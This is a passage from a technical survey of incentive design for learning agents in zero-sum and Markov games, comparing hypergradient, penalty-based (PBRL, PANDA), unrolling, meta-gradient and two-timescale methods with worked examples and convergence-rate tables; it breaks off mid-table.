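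The gradient can also lead away from the best incentive. Suppose a single player can supply zero, one or two units of something, earns θ for each, and pays an extra 1.5 for supplying the second. Its rewards are 0, θ and 2θ − 1.5. The designer's losses for the three choices are 0.5, 1 and 0, perhaps because one unit is useless without the other. At λ = 0.1 and θ = −0.3, a small increase in θ mainly makes the player supply one unit more often, which raises the loss. Gradient descent therefore lowers θ, and the loss approaches 0.5, although at θ = 2 the player would nearly always supply two units and the loss would be close to zero.

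If F is convex, every stationary point is a global minimum, as Wang and colleagues note. Convexity is hard to establish when F depends on the players' reactions, but it is not always needed. In the unregularised bonus game with a target of 60 per cent, F is convex only for θ between −2 and 1, yet its only stationary point above −2 is the correct answer, θ = −2/3. A designer who doesn't know whether F has such properties can start from several values of θ and keep the best result. This requires solving the game more times and still does not guarantee finding the global minimum.

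### Incentives that change nothing

In some directions the hypergradient is zero everywhere, because the incentive cannot affect behaviour. Potential-based shaping, which Devlin and Kudenko studied for multi-agent systems in 2011, produces incentives of this kind. The designer assigns a number Φ(s) to every state and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to player 1's reward for moving from state s to state s′. In a zero-sum game, player 2's reward falls by the same amount. Over a whole game, the discounted additions are

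(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

All terms cancel except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Both players' values therefore shift by an amount that no policy can change, so every best response and every equilibrium stays the same. The argument also holds with entropy regularisation. If games end after finitely many steps, the terms cancel fully only if Φ is zero in the final state.

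The game from the first section alternates between matching pennies and a second payoff table, with γ = 0.9. Setting Φ = 1 for matching pennies and 0 for the other state takes 1 from the row player in every round of matching pennies and gives it 0.9 in every round of the second table. The row player's equilibrium value starting from matching pennies falls from 4.74 to 3.74, and neither player changes its policy.

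A designer could choose such an incentive by accident. To encourage exploration, for example, the designer might pay a player for each step towards a neglected part of a grid and charge for each step away. If the designer also discounts these amounts to match the formula, the equilibrium will not change.

Zheng and colleagues' small problem, with 45 adjustable rewards and five states, has five independent shaping directions. These are among the 25 or more directions that have no first-order effect, but a shaping change has no effect at any size. If the loss depends on θ only through the players' policies, gradient descent never moves along a shaping direction, so any shaping component in the initial incentives remains at the end. Adding a small penalty on the size of the incentives to f would remove components that only increase the penalty.

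### When the designer already knows the target policies

A designer who knows exactly which policies the players should follow may not need a hypergradient. *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023), by Wu and co-authors, studies the smallest change to the rewards that makes a given pair of policies the equilibrium. With the policies fixed, the equilibrium conditions are linear in the unknown rewards, so there is no lower-level problem to solve.

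In a single state, let μ and ν be the target policies of players 1 and 2, Q the table of player 1's payoffs including the value of what follows, and v the value of the state. Every action that player 1 uses must earn v against ν, and every action it doesn't use must earn less than v by some margin. Player 2's actions must meet the same conditions against μ, with the inequality reversed. In a game with a fixed number of steps, each entry of Q is an immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state, so these conditions are linear in the rewards and values together. Minimising the total change in rewards is then a convex problem, so any local minimum is global. The designer can also fix or bound v, and can bound the rewards.

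A pair of policies can be the unique equilibrium of an unregularised game only if both players use the same number of actions in each state. If player 1 mixes k actions and player 2 mixes m, player 1's k probabilities must satisfy m conditions, of which m − 1 keep player 2 indifferent and one makes the probabilities sum to one. If k is greater than m, player 1 can shift its probabilities slightly without disturbing the equilibrium, so the equilibrium is not unique. The conditions also have degenerate solutions. A table in which every entry equals v satisfies all the equalities, but then any pair of policies is an equilibrium. Adding a small random multiple of a game that has the target as its only equilibrium avoids this.

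For the bonus game's target of 60 per cent, one solution with the smallest total change is

| | Column player: first side | Column player: second side |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player: first side** | 2/3 | −2/3 |
| **Row player: second side** | −1 | 1 |

The row player now uses its first row 60 per cent of the time, the column player still mixes evenly, and the value is still zero. The total change to the rewards is 2/3, the same as the fine on one cell. The fine also moved the column player to 60 per cent and lowered the row player's expected reward by 0.20 a round, so a designer who can change every reward has more control for the same total change.

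Regularisation makes the problem simpler. Every action has a positive probability, and the equilibrium conditions require only that

(Qν)(a) − λ log μ(a) is the same for every action a of player 1, and

(Qᵀμ)(b) + λ log ν(b) is the same for every action b of player 2.

These are also linear in the rewards. The regularised equilibrium is always unique, so the players can have different numbers of actions and no margin or perturbation is needed. If the rewards are unrestricted, a solution always exists, for example Q(a, b) = λ log μ(a) − λ log ν(b).

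*The Game Changer Problem* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers designers who can use only a fixed set of rewards, such as a win, a draw and a loss. The goal is to make a chosen pair of pure actions the unique equilibrium of a single-round, two-player zero-sum game. The payoff for that pair must be higher than every other payoff in its column, or the row player would switch, and lower than every other payoff in its row, or the column player would. This requires at least three different reward values, and Han and colleagues show that three are always enough. The result does not depend on players computing Nash equilibria, because the chosen pair is also the only coarse correlated equilibrium, a weaker kind of equilibrium that the average play of many simple learning rules approaches.

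In matching pennies with rewards of −1, 0 and 1, suppose the designer wants both players to choose their first side. The target cell must become 0 and the cell to its right must become 1, a total change of 3. If rewards could be any real number, the total could get arbitrarily close to 2 but never reach it, because the inequalities are strict. Earlier methods therefore had to add a margin and accept a slightly larger total change. With a fixed set of rewards, the gap between neighbouring values provides the margin, and Han and colleagues' algorithm finds the exact minimum. It tries each permitted value for the target cell and moves every other reward to the nearest value that satisfies the inequalities.

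Repeating this for every pair of actions finds the best pure outcome for the designer, after accounting for the cost of the changes, without getting stuck at a local minimum. In a Markov game, the same search over deterministic policies soon becomes impractical as states are added. Five states and three actions per player already give 59,049 pairs of policies, and each further state multiplies that number by nine.

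These methods also need the freedom to change individual rewards. Wang and colleagues' designer controls only the values of two coins or two pools of water, and usually no setting of two numbers makes a chosen pair of policies the equilibrium. Their designer also has no target policy, only a preference for more exploration. Zheng and colleagues' designer can change all 45 rewards in the small problem, but a designer who wants a sentinel to stay out of six cells still doesn't know which policies would achieve that. In such problems the designer has to search over incentives and equilibria together, and a hypergradient gives a direction for that search.

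## Can the second derivatives be avoided?

A designer who wants to avoid the equilibrium Jacobian can treat the players' policies as extra variables and add a penalty to the designer's loss whenever those policies are out of equilibrium. Minimising this penalised loss takes only first derivatives. The designer needs a penalty that is zero exactly when the policies are in equilibrium, and a way to recover the hypergradient from the penalised problem.

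### The Nikaido–Isoda function

Nikaidô and Isoda proposed a suitable penalty in 1955. Their function adds up what each player could gain by switching to a best response while the other stays put:

g(θ, φ) = [max V¹(·, φ²) − V¹(φ¹, φ²)] + [max V²(φ¹, ·) − V²(φ¹, φ²)].

The dot marks the policy that the maximum ranges over. Neither bracket can be negative, because each player can keep its current policy. Their sum is therefore zero only if both brackets are zero, so that each policy is a best response to the other. The sum is the players' combined gain from deviating, which measured the error of regularised equilibria earlier, but here the values include the entropy terms.

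In a zero-sum game V² = −V¹, so the two current values cancel and leave

g(θ, φ) = max V¹(·, φ²) − min V¹(φ¹, ·).

The first term depends only on player 2's policy and the second only on player 1's, so g evaluates each policy separately, against the opponent who exploits it best.

In the bonus game at θ = 0 without entropy, g = |2p − 1| + |2q − 1|. If the row player uses its first row 60 per cent of the time and the column player mixes evenly, g is 0.2, because the column player could win 0.2 a round by always choosing the second column. This function has a corner at the equilibrium, where neither player has a unique best response. Entropy smooths this corner, and with λ = 0.5, g is close to 5(p − ½)² + 5(q − ½)² near the equilibrium.

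The designer's problem is now to minimise f subject to g = 0. A penalty method replaces the constraint with a price and minimises

f(θ, φ) + c·g(θ, φ),

where c is the penalty weight. Minimising f alone over θ and the policies would pick p = 0.6 for any θ, as the first section noted. With the penalty, a pair of policies that the players would abandon costs the designer c times what they could gain by abandoning it.

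### The first penalty method for Markov games

Shen, Yang and Chen applied this idea to zero-sum Markov games in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*. Most of their framework concerns a single follower, for which they offer two penalties. One is based on how far the follower's value falls short of the best possible, and the other on the Bellman error, the mismatch between a state's value and the value implied by the next step. For two players, they use the Nikaido–Isoda function as the penalty. An inner loop approximates the best responses by policy mirror descent, which penalises large policy changes. The algorithm then updates θ and the policies together to improve the penalised objective.

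They report that the method needs about c/ε iterations, up to logarithmic factors, to reach accuracy ε, and that c must be of order 1/δ to keep g below δ. The same order for c follows if the designer's loss f varies by at most R. At a global minimum of f + cg, the value of f + cg is no larger than f at any equilibrium, since g is zero there. So cg is at most R, and g is at most R/c. With R = 1 and δ = 0.01, c = 100 is enough.

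Zheng and colleagues object that this method is guaranteed to reach only a stationary point of the penalised objective, which need not be a stationary point of the designer's original problem. Shen, Yang and Chen show that a local or global minimum of the penalised problem recovers a local or global solution of the original one, to within the chosen accuracy. But a gradient method may stop at a stationary point that is neither kind of minimum, and their result does not cover such points, so the objection describes the guarantee accurately. Whether such a point is bad for the designer depends on the shape of the penalised objective, and the newer method makes assumptions about that shape.

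### PANDA, step by step

Zheng and colleagues' method, PANDA (penalty-augmented Nikaido–Isoda descent-ascent), keeps four policies: the pair φ = (φ¹, φ²) and two exploiters. Exploiter φ̃¹ plays as player 1 against φ², and φ̃² plays as player 2 against φ¹.

For a fixed θ, the algorithm repeats two operations K times.

1. Each exploiter takes one policy-gradient step towards a best response. The algorithm estimates both gradients from sampled games.
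2. The pair φ takes one step down the gradient of f/c + g, using the current exploiters in place of exact best responses.

In the second operation, each policy in the pair learns to do better against its own exploiter, while the term f/c nudges it towards what the designer wants. After K rounds, the algorithm updates θ once and starts the next K rounds from its current policies, which are still nearly right because θ has changed only a little.

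The nudge looks much like adding the designer's objective to the players' own rewards, which Wang and colleagues rejected. But PANDA uses the pair φ only to compute a gradient. Real players who receive the final θ will settle at the equilibrium φ*(θ), which the pair approaches as c grows.

The update of θ follows the gradient

∇θf + c[∇θV¹(φ̃¹, φ²) − ∇θV¹(φ¹, φ̃²)].

Both value gradients are computed with the policies held fixed. For the exploiters, Danskin's theorem justifies this: the derivative of a maximum equals the derivative of the objective with the maximiser held fixed. HPGD holds its follower's policy fixed for the same reason. The argument also applies to the pair φ, because it minimises f + cg for the current θ.

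With the policies fixed, θ affects only the rewards, so

∇θV¹ = E[Σₜ γᵗ ∇θr(sₜ, aₜ; θ)].

The designer goes through recorded games and adds up the derivatives of the rewards with respect to the incentives. If θ is the value of a coin, this sum is the discounted number of times player 1 collects it, minus the discounted number for player 2. The update compares this difference when player 1's exploiter faces φ² with the difference when φ¹ faces player 2's exploiter. One batch of games for each match-up is enough to compute the derivatives for all the incentives. This step uses no score function, and the policy updates need only first derivatives, so the designer avoids the errors that automatic differentiation makes in second derivatives.

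### Why the error shrinks like 1/c

At the exact equilibrium, each exploiter would copy the policy it replaces. The two match-ups would then be identical, so their difference would be zero and the designer would learn nothing about how the players respond to θ. The nudge prevents this by moving the pair φ a distance proportional to 1/c from equilibrium. Multiplying the resulting difference by c restores the scale.

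Let G contain the second derivatives of g in the policy parameters and M the mixed derivatives in φ and θ, both at the equilibrium. Suppose for simplicity that G is invertible. Since g has its minimum at φ*(θ) for every θ, its gradient in φ is zero there, and implicit differentiation gives dφ*/dθ = −G⁻¹M. The minimiser of f + cg lies at about

φ* − (1/c)G⁻¹∇φf.

The gradient of g in θ is zero at φ*, and at the displaced point it is about −(1/c)MᵀG⁻¹∇φf. Multiplying by c gives −MᵀG⁻¹∇φf, which equals (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ∇φf, the part of the hypergradient that passes through the players. The method thus estimates this term by a finite difference, without building G or M, whereas Differentiable Arbitrating computes it from a linear system. The next terms in the expansion of ∇θg are of order 1/c², so multiplying by c leaves an error of order 1/c. Evaluating ∇θf at the displaced policies adds another error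 of the same order.

We can check this in the bonus game. At θ = 0 and λ = 0.5, with the loss (p − 0.6)², the true hypergradient is 0.01. The game's payoff depends on θ only in the bonus cell, so the penalised gradient is c(p̃q − pq̃), where p̃ and q̃ are the exploiters' probabilities of playing the first row and the first column.

| c | Use of the first row | g | Penalised gradient | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
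| 1 | 0.5167 | 0.0014 | 0.0089 | 0.0011 |
| 4 | 0.5048 | 0.00011 | 0.0097 | 0.0003 |
| 10 | 0.5020 | 0.00002 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.5002 | 0.0000002 | 0.00999 | 0.00001 |

The error is close to 0.0012/c throughout. Even at c = 1 the sign is right, so the designer would lower θ. A naive derivative misses the column player's retreat. Here the retreat enters through that player's exploiter, which moves to the second column when the row player overuses its first row.

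Zheng and colleagues take the 1/c bound from *On Finding Small Hypergradients in Bilevel Optimization*, a 2024 paper by Chen, Xu and Zhang on bilevel problems in general, and make their assumptions partly so that its result applies.

### The price in samples

A large c removes the systematic error but amplifies the noise. At c = 4 the two match-ups in the bonus game land on the bonus cell with probabilities 0.2500 and 0.2476, and the designer has to measure the difference. With separate random draws, the designer needs about six million rounds of each match-up to reduce the standard error of the gradient to 0.001, a tenth of the true value. At c = 10 the designer needs about 37 million. Using the same random draws for both match-ups reduces the number at c = 4 to roughly 110,000, but this helps less in a long game because the two plays soon diverge.

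Starting from the exact equilibrium, implicit differentiation needs about 300 rounds to reach the same accuracy here. This comparison is overly favorable to implicit differentiation because the sampled Jacobian happens to have no noise at θ = 0. Still, finite differences generally need more samples than a formula for the derivative, and this is true of PANDA too.

The convergence theorem contains the same trade-off. It bounds the average squared length of the true hypergradient over T updates of θ by a sum of five terms. The table lists them without constants. B is the number of samples used to estimate the gradient of f, B_J is the number of games used for each estimate of the players' gradients, and H is the number of moves after which the designer stops a game.

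| Source of error | Size | Setting that brings it down to ε |
|---|---|---|
| Too few updates of θ | 1/T | T = 1/ε |
| Finite penalty weight | 1/c² | c = 1/√ε |
| Noise in the players' gradients | c²/B_J | B_J = 1/ε² |
| Noise in the gradient of f | 1/B | B = 1/ε |
| Games cut off after H moves | c²γ²ᴴH² | H of order log(1/ε) |

Each update of θ requires K inner rounds. Under the theorem's assumptions, every inner round shrinks the remaining error in the policies by a constant factor, so K only has to grow as log c to offset the multiplication by c. The total number of sampled games is T·K·(B + B_J), which is about 1/ε³ up to logarithmic factors. One factor of 1/ε comes from the updates of θ. The other two come from the batch size, which needs one factor to average away the noise and another to offset the c² that multiplies it.

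Since ε bounds the squared length of the gradient, halving the length means dividing ε by four. The designer then needs twice the penalty weight, four times as many updates and 16 times as many games in each batch, which makes 64 times as many games overall.

### How do the rates compare?

Zheng and colleagues compare these rates with those of earlier methods. Five of these methods handle followers who do not affect one another: HPGD (Thoma and colleagues), PARL (Chakraborty and colleagues), SoBiRL (Yang, Gao and Yuan), First-Order BRL (Gaur and colleagues) and SLAC (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues). The comparison also includes PBRL, the penalty method of Shen, Yang and Chen.

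| Method | Lower level | Updates | Sampled games | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARL | One follower | 1/ε | Exact gradients | First and second |
| PBRL | One follower | 1/ε^1.5 | Exact gradients | First |
| HPGD | One follower | 1/ε² | No bound listed | First |
| SoBiRL | One follower | 1/ε^1.5 | 1/ε^3.5 | First |
| First-Order BRL | One follower | 1/ε | 1/ε³ | First |
| SLAC | One follower | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ | First |
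| Differentiable Arbitrating | Zero-sum game | 1/ε | Exact gradients | First and second |
| PBRL | Zero-sum game | 1/ε^1.5 | Exact gradients | First |
| PANDA | Zero-sum game | 1/ε | 1/ε³ | First |

The list also includes a meta-gradient method for incentive design, which has no convergence result.

PANDA's rates match the best in the list for a single follower, so by this measure a second, opposing player makes the problem no harder. It is the only one of the methods for games with a bound on the number of samples. It needs no fewer updates than Differentiable Arbitrating, but each update avoids solving a linear system. This saves less computation if the designer would otherwise have used an iterative solver that never stores the matrix.

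The figure of 1/ε^1.5 for PBRL agrees with the c/ε given in the PBRL paper if c grows as 1/√ε. The extra factor of c comes from the curvature of f + cg, which grows in proportion to c, so an algorithm that moves θ and the policies together on that function must take steps of size 1/c. PANDA first brings the policies close to their minimum, which leaves a function of θ alone. This function closely follows the designer's true loss, and its curvature does not grow with c. The policy steps don't have to shrink either, because they act on f/c + g.

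The rates in this table are given in updates, but the work in one update differs by row. One update of Differentiable Arbitrating includes solving the whole game, while one update of PANDA includes K rounds with three gradient steps on four policies. The rates also omit constants that depend on the game, and for PANDA these can be very large.

### What does the theorem assume?

Zheng and colleagues write that PANDA converges without convexity assumptions. The work that convexity would do falls to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition. A function h satisfies it with constant μ > 0 if

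‖∇h‖² ≥ 2μ(h − min h)

everywhere. The gradient can then be small only where h is close to its minimum, so every stationary point is a global minimum and gradient descent closes the gap at a geometric rate. The minimum need not be unique, so PANDA needs no repair for the redundant softmax scores that make the equilibrium Jacobian singular.

For g alone, the paper proves the condition. The proof fixes one player's policy, which turns the other player's problem into a single-agent one, and then applies a known result for softmax policies with entropy. If both players have the same entropy weight λ, the constant is

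μ = (1 − γ)(λ/|S|) · (min ρ)² · (min π)²,

where min ρ is the smallest probability of starting in any state and min π is the smallest probability that either policy gives to any action. In the bonus game at λ = 0.5, this formula gives 0.125 at the equilibrium, while the true value close to it is 1.25.

In larger games the formula can give a tiny μ. With five states, a uniform starting distribution, γ = 0.99, λ = 0.1 and no action probability below 0.01, μ is 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The theorem requires step sizes of order κ⁻⁵ for the policy pair, where κ is a smoothness constant divided by the smallest PŁ constant. If the smoothness constant is 1, that is about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁶, and the proof's requirement on K, nominally of order log c, includes a factor above 10⁵⁰. These settings are unusable in practice, and Zheng and colleagues use steps of 0.1 in a test of this size. The theorem shows how the required effort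 grows as ε shrinks, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of that effort.

The constant μ also depends on an assumed lower bound on the action probabilities. Entropy guarantees such a bound at the equilibrium, although it can be very low. The theorem needs the bound to hold for every policy the algorithm passes through, but the algorithm doesn't limit the softmax scores, so gradient updates can push a probability below it. A designer could add a step that raises any such probability back to the bound, but the proof would then have to cover that step.

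Other conditions are milder. Rewards must be bounded and smooth in θ, play must be able to start in every state, and the gradient estimates for f must be correct on average. The second derivatives of f and of the players' values must also change smoothly. The algorithm never computes these derivatives, but the hypergradient's definition still includes them. The theorem covers only policy tables, so it does not apply to the neural networks in the sentinel game.

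### The condition that is assumed for the sum

The most important assumption is that f/c + g also satisfies the PŁ condition, with the same constant for all θ and every c above some threshold c₀. The proof for g does not extend to the sum, because f can be any smooth function of the policies.

Suppose the designer of the bonus game wants the row player to be predictable and uses the loss f = −(2p − 1)², again at θ = 0 and λ = 0.5. With c above about 1.09, the only stationary point of f + cg is the equilibrium, p = q = ½. With c = 0.9, there are five stationary points. The equilibrium is still a local minimum, but f + cg is lower near p = 0.01 and p = 0.99, where the players are far from equilibrium. The PŁ condition fails because the equilibrium is a stationary point but not the global minimum, and an algorithm that starts there stays there.

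The assumption is plausible for large c. Far from equilibrium, the gradient of g outweighs that of f/c. Close to equilibrium, the curvature of g outweighs that of f/c once c exceeds L_f/μ, where L_f bounds the curvature of f. With the guaranteed μ of 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ and L_f = 1, this threshold is above a billion, and the noise term grows with the square of c. The bonus game needed a penalty weight c of only 1.09, so the real threshold may be modest, but a designer has no practical way to compute it. Trying several values of c and checking that g ends up near zero would reveal policies stuck far from equilibrium, but it would not establish the condition for every θ.

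The strength of the objection to PBRL depends on the same assumption. If f/c + g satisfies the PŁ condition, then at any stationary point of f + cg in θ and φ together, the policies are a global minimum for the given θ. The gradient in θ, which is zero there, therefore equals the one PANDA would compute with perfect best responses. Since that gradient differs from the true hypergradient by at most order 1/c, the point is also nearly stationary for the designer's original problem. So under PANDA's assumptions, the older method targets the same kind of point, provided that no constraint on θ or the policies is active there. PANDA's theoretical advances over PBRL are its faster rate and its treatment of sampling noise. The link back to the original problem comes from an assumption that could be made for either method.

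## Must the designer wait for equilibrium before each update?

Solving the game before every change of θ takes a lot of computation, most of it for incentives that the designer will soon replace. Under the worst-case bounds in the earlier examples, the designer could have to solve the game 4,000 times at 200,000 iterations each, which would require 800 million updates by the players. Starting each solution from the previous equilibrium lowers this number, but the designer still has to wait for the players to reach equilibrium before each update.

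Liu and colleagues measured this extra computation in a problem with 100 polluting firms and a separate emission tax for each. They compared three methods using the same starting point, learning rates and tolerances.

| Method | Tax updates | Time per update | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve the game, then differentiate through the solver's steps | 519 | 137.9 ms | 71.6 s |
| Solve the game, then use implicit differentiation | 626 | 18.0 ms | 11.3 s |
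| Move designer and firms together | 813 | 2.6 ms | 2.1 s |

The last method needs the most updates but finishes in less than a fifth of the time the next fastest takes. A designer can also save time with the first method by differentiating through only a few of the players' learning steps, without waiting for the rest.

### Differentiating through the players' learning

Unrolling treats training as an ordinary calculation and applies the chain rule to every step. Suppose both players take gradient steps of size η from policies φ₀:

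φ₁ = φ₀ + ηu(θ, φ₀),

φ₂ = φ₁ + ηu(θ, φ₁).

The starting policies do not depend on the new incentive, so the derivative of the first step is

dφ₁/dθ = η∇θu(θ, φ₀).

In the second step θ acts twice, once through the rewards and once through φ₁:

dφ₂/dθ = dφ₁/dθ + η[∇θu(θ, φ₁) + ∇φu(θ, φ₁) · dφ₁/dθ].

The matrix ∇φu first appears in the second step, so a designer who unrolls only one step leaves out the players' reactions to each other. Further steps add terms in the same pattern. If the players start at equilibrium, the resulting gradient is the truncated Neumann series that an iterative solver produces. With a small enough η, it approaches the gradient from implicit differentiation as the number of steps grows.

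The table shows the unrolled estimates of p′ in the bonus game at θ = 0, with λ = 0.5 and η = 0.1.

| Steps unrolled | Estimate of p′ |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.050 |
| 2 | +0.070 |
| 4 | +0.033 |
| 5 | −0.006 |
| 10 | −0.100 |
| 20 | −0.053 |
| No limit | −0.050 |

The estimate has the wrong sign until the fifth step because the bonus pushes the row player towards its first row immediately, while the column player's retreat takes several updates to build up. This error is called truncation bias, and sampling more games does not reduce it.

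Unrolling further takes more memory, because working backwards through training requires every intermediate policy. Policies with 100,000 weights in total take up 0.4 megabytes, so 10,000 updates need 4 gigabytes, not counting the sampled games. Carrying the matrix dφ/dθ forwards during training avoids storing this history, but the matrix has a column for every incentive parameter. With 45 parameters, it holds 4.5 million numbers, and each learning step has to update all of them.

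### Looking one update ahead

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, accept the truncation and unroll one step. Their designer trains a neural network that sets incentives according to the current state and the agents' actions. Each round of training has three stages:

1. The agents play with their current policies, and each takes one policy-gradient step to increase its own reward, including the incentive.
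2. The agents play again with their updated policies.
3. The designer measures its objective in these new games and follows the gradient back through the agents' learning step to the incentive network.

The second set of games matters because an incentive changes an agent's behaviour only after the agent has learned from it. Yang and colleagues contrast this with earlier single-agent meta-gradient methods, which did not use the updated policy to generate the games for the outer update. Their method reuses the evaluation games as the agents' next training data to avoid playing twice as many games. The designer needs the agents' policy parameters and gradients, although Yang and colleagues suggest replacing these with models trained to imitate the agents.

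The method was first tested on Escape Room, a small game in which an agent gets 10 for leaving through a door, but only if enough others pull a lever, which loses each of them 1. The designer can add up to 2 to an agent's reward. With five agents, of whom two must pull the lever, the best total after subtracting the incentives is about 26. With ten agents and five at the lever, it is about 40. The method reached both values by giving the lever-pullers slightly more than 1.

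A designer trained by ordinary reinforcement learning failed on the same game in seven of eight runs. It learned from the reward in each episode, which contains no information about how that episode's incentives will change later behaviour. The one successful run used the same random seed as the search for the designer's settings.

In Cleanup, a grid game where apples grow only if somebody clears the waste, the one-step method led one agent to clean while another collected apples. The method also set taxes in a simulated economy, where the objective was productivity times equality, and outperformed both the ordinary reinforcement-learning designer and the US federal tax schedule. But when the agents had first trained without taxes, welfare fell abruptly in one of four runs.

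The tax experiment also shows how a short horizon can affect the designer's choices. By episode 1,300 of one run, the designer was taxing skilled agents heavily enough to make incomes almost equal, and measured welfare peaked. The agents then earned less, and productivity reached its lowest point near episode 8,900. It recovered between episodes 25,000 and 100,000 as the designer changed the taxes. Yang and colleagues explain that the designer could inflate welfare by equalizing incomes because taxes do not affect productivity immediately.

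One step may be enough in Escape Room because a payment for pulling the lever directly encourages the desired action, but it is not enough in the bonus game. There, the one-step derivative of p is ηq, which is always positive, so a designer aiming for 60 per cent use of the first row raises θ whenever p is below 0.6. At λ = 0.5, however, raising θ from 0 to 4 lowers the equilibrium value of p from 0.50 to 0.33. Lowering θ to about −1 would instead raise p to 0.53, the highest value possible at this λ.

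The method has no convergence guarantee, and the bonus game shows why one would be hard to prove without further assumptions. Each update improves the outcome one learning step ahead, which need not improve the equilibrium. Even if everything settles, the designer may stop at the wrong incentive. When the loss depends on θ only through the policies, the one-step method stops where

(∇θu)ᵀ∇φf = 0,

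while a stationary point of the designer's problem satisfies

(∇θu)ᵀ[∇φuᵀ]⁻¹∇φf = 0.

The two conditions agree in special cases, but in general they pick out different incentives.

### Moving the designer and the players together

Liu and colleagues' simultaneous method keeps the inverse matrix but does not wait for the players to reach equilibrium, where the implicit formula is exact. In each round, the players take one learning step, then the designer evaluates the formula at their current strategies and takes one step.

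At first the resulting gradient can be badly wrong. Suppose the players in the bonus game are at p = 0.7 and q = 0.5, with θ = 0 and λ = 0.5. The formula gives p′ = −0.087, which has the same sign as the equilibrium value of −0.05. But p is above the row player's 60 per cent target, so the designer raises θ to bring it down. At equilibrium p would be 0.5, which is below the target, so the designer should lower θ.

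This error disappears as the players approach the equilibrium for the current incentive, where the formula is exact. They approach it if the incentive stays fixed, so the designer has to change the incentive slowly enough for them to keep up. Near equilibrium in the bonus game, players with η = 0.1 close about a tenth of the remaining distance at each update. If the designer changes θ by 0.01 each time, they stay at most about 0.013 behind the moving equilibrium. Halving the change in θ halves this lag.

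Liu and colleagues use a two-timescale method, which makes the lag vanish by shrinking the designer's steps faster than the players'. The table gives their step sizes at round k, without constants, when strategies can be any list of numbers and when they are probabilities over a finite set of actions.

| | Unconstrained strategies | Action probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| **Designer's step** | 1/k | 1/k^(1/2) |
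| **Players' step** | 1/k^(2/3) | 1/k^(2/7) |
| **Share of uniform play mixed in** | None | 1/k^(4/7) |
| **Bound on both errors** | 1/k^(2/3) | 1/k^(2/7) |

The two errors are the expected squared distance of θ from its best value and the expected divergence of the strategies from equilibrium. To cut the bound by a factor of ten, the designer needs about 32 times as many rounds in the unconstrained case and about 3,200 times as many when the strategies are action probabilities.

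The uniform play keeps probabilities away from zero. When Liu and colleagues left it out of a road-pricing test with 20 tolled links in the Sioux Falls traffic network, the algorithm failed after a few rounds. They also tried shrinking the players' steps as fast as the designer's, or faster, but the step sizes from the theorem gave the quickest and most stable convergence.

The theorem assumes that, for every permitted θ, the players' slopes point strongly enough towards a single equilibrium from every starting point. It also assumes that the slopes change smoothly and that the Jacobian has a bounded inverse at every strategy the players might pass through. Any noise in the payoffs that players observe must average to zero and have bounded variance.

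A single-round zero-sum game with entropy satisfies the condition on the direction of the slopes. Markov games generally do not, because a player's value need not be concave in its policy. The Jacobian may also be singular away from equilibrium, since the earlier argument that it is invertible relied on both players being at a maximum. Liu and colleagues treat only static games, so their convergence result does not transfer to the games of Wang and colleagues. For Markov games, Zheng and colleagues have a proof for a compromise in which the players take a logarithmic number of steps between incentive changes.

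### What makes the convergence global?

The global convergence claimed in Liu and colleagues' title assumes that the designer's loss at equilibrium, F(θ), is strongly convex, so that it curves upwards in every direction and has only one stationary point. Without convexity, they say, the algorithm can still converge to a local minimum.

Assuming strong convexity rules out some very simple problems. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) describes two roads between the same pair of towns. The travel time on each road equals the share of drivers using it, and each driver takes the road with the lower sum of time and toll. Total travel time is lowest, at ½, when equal tolls split the drivers evenly. If one toll exceeds the other by more than 1, everyone takes the cheaper road and the total is 1. A small change in either toll then doesn't change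 the total, so a gradient-based designer that starts with tolls of 2 and 0 stays there.

F is not strongly convex even near the best tolls, because raising both tolls by the same amount leaves F unchanged. The same problem arises in any game where the designer can apply potential-based shaping, unless the designer's loss includes a penalty on the incentives.

Maheshwari and colleagues replace the gradient with a rule based on externalities, the costs that a player's action imposes on others. If a share x of the drivers uses a road, their total travel time is x², which rises at a rate of 2x as more drivers join. A new driver bears x of that increase, so the externality is the remaining x. The designer moves each toll towards the current externality. When everyone is on the second road, the externalities are 0 and 1, so the tolls move away from 2 and 0. They stop changing only when both equal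 ½ and the drivers split evenly.

This rule needs neither the Jacobian nor the players' learning rule. The designer must still move more slowly than the players, and the players must converge under any fixed incentive. The designer must also be able to pay or charge separately for each player's action, which Wang and colleagues' designer cannot do because it can adjust only two coins.

### What if the players learn differently?

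Each way of computing the gradient relies on a different assumption about the agents who will receive the incentives.

| Approach | Assumption about the agents | Consequence if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the game first | They reach equilibrium | The gradient describes behaviour that does not occur |
| Unroll their learning | The designer knows how they learn | The predicted response may have the wrong size or sign |
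| Move together | They adapt faster than the designer | The gradient is based on reactions to earlier incentives |

A designer who unrolls the players' updates can get the sign of the response wrong just by misjudging how fast they learn. Suppose the designer in the bonus game assumes that both players use η = 0.1 and predicts a response of +0.07 after two updates. If the column player actually learns five times as fast, its retreat outweighs the row player's first reaction, and the response is −0.01. The equilibrium is the same in both cases, so this mistake would not affect a designer who waited for equilibrium and used implicit differentiation.

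In a simulation, a designer that updates incentives while the players are still learning can choose both its own step size and theirs, but with real drivers or firms it controls only its own. If they adapt slowly, the designer has to leave each incentive in place for longer, which brings back much of the waiting that the method was meant to avoid.

Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, measured the effect of assuming the wrong learning rate for the agents. Their agents played Stag Hunt, a game with two stable outcomes, one of which pays both players more. A mediator, an outside party that adds payments to the agents' rewards, had 500 steps to bring them to the better outcome. The agents' average learning rate was either 0.7 or 1.0. The table shows how often each payment strategy brought the agents within 0.01 of the goal, with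 the average total payment in brackets.

| Mediator's strategy | Agents with rate 0.7 | Agents with rate 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for 0.7 | 99% (10.6) | 100% (8.2) |
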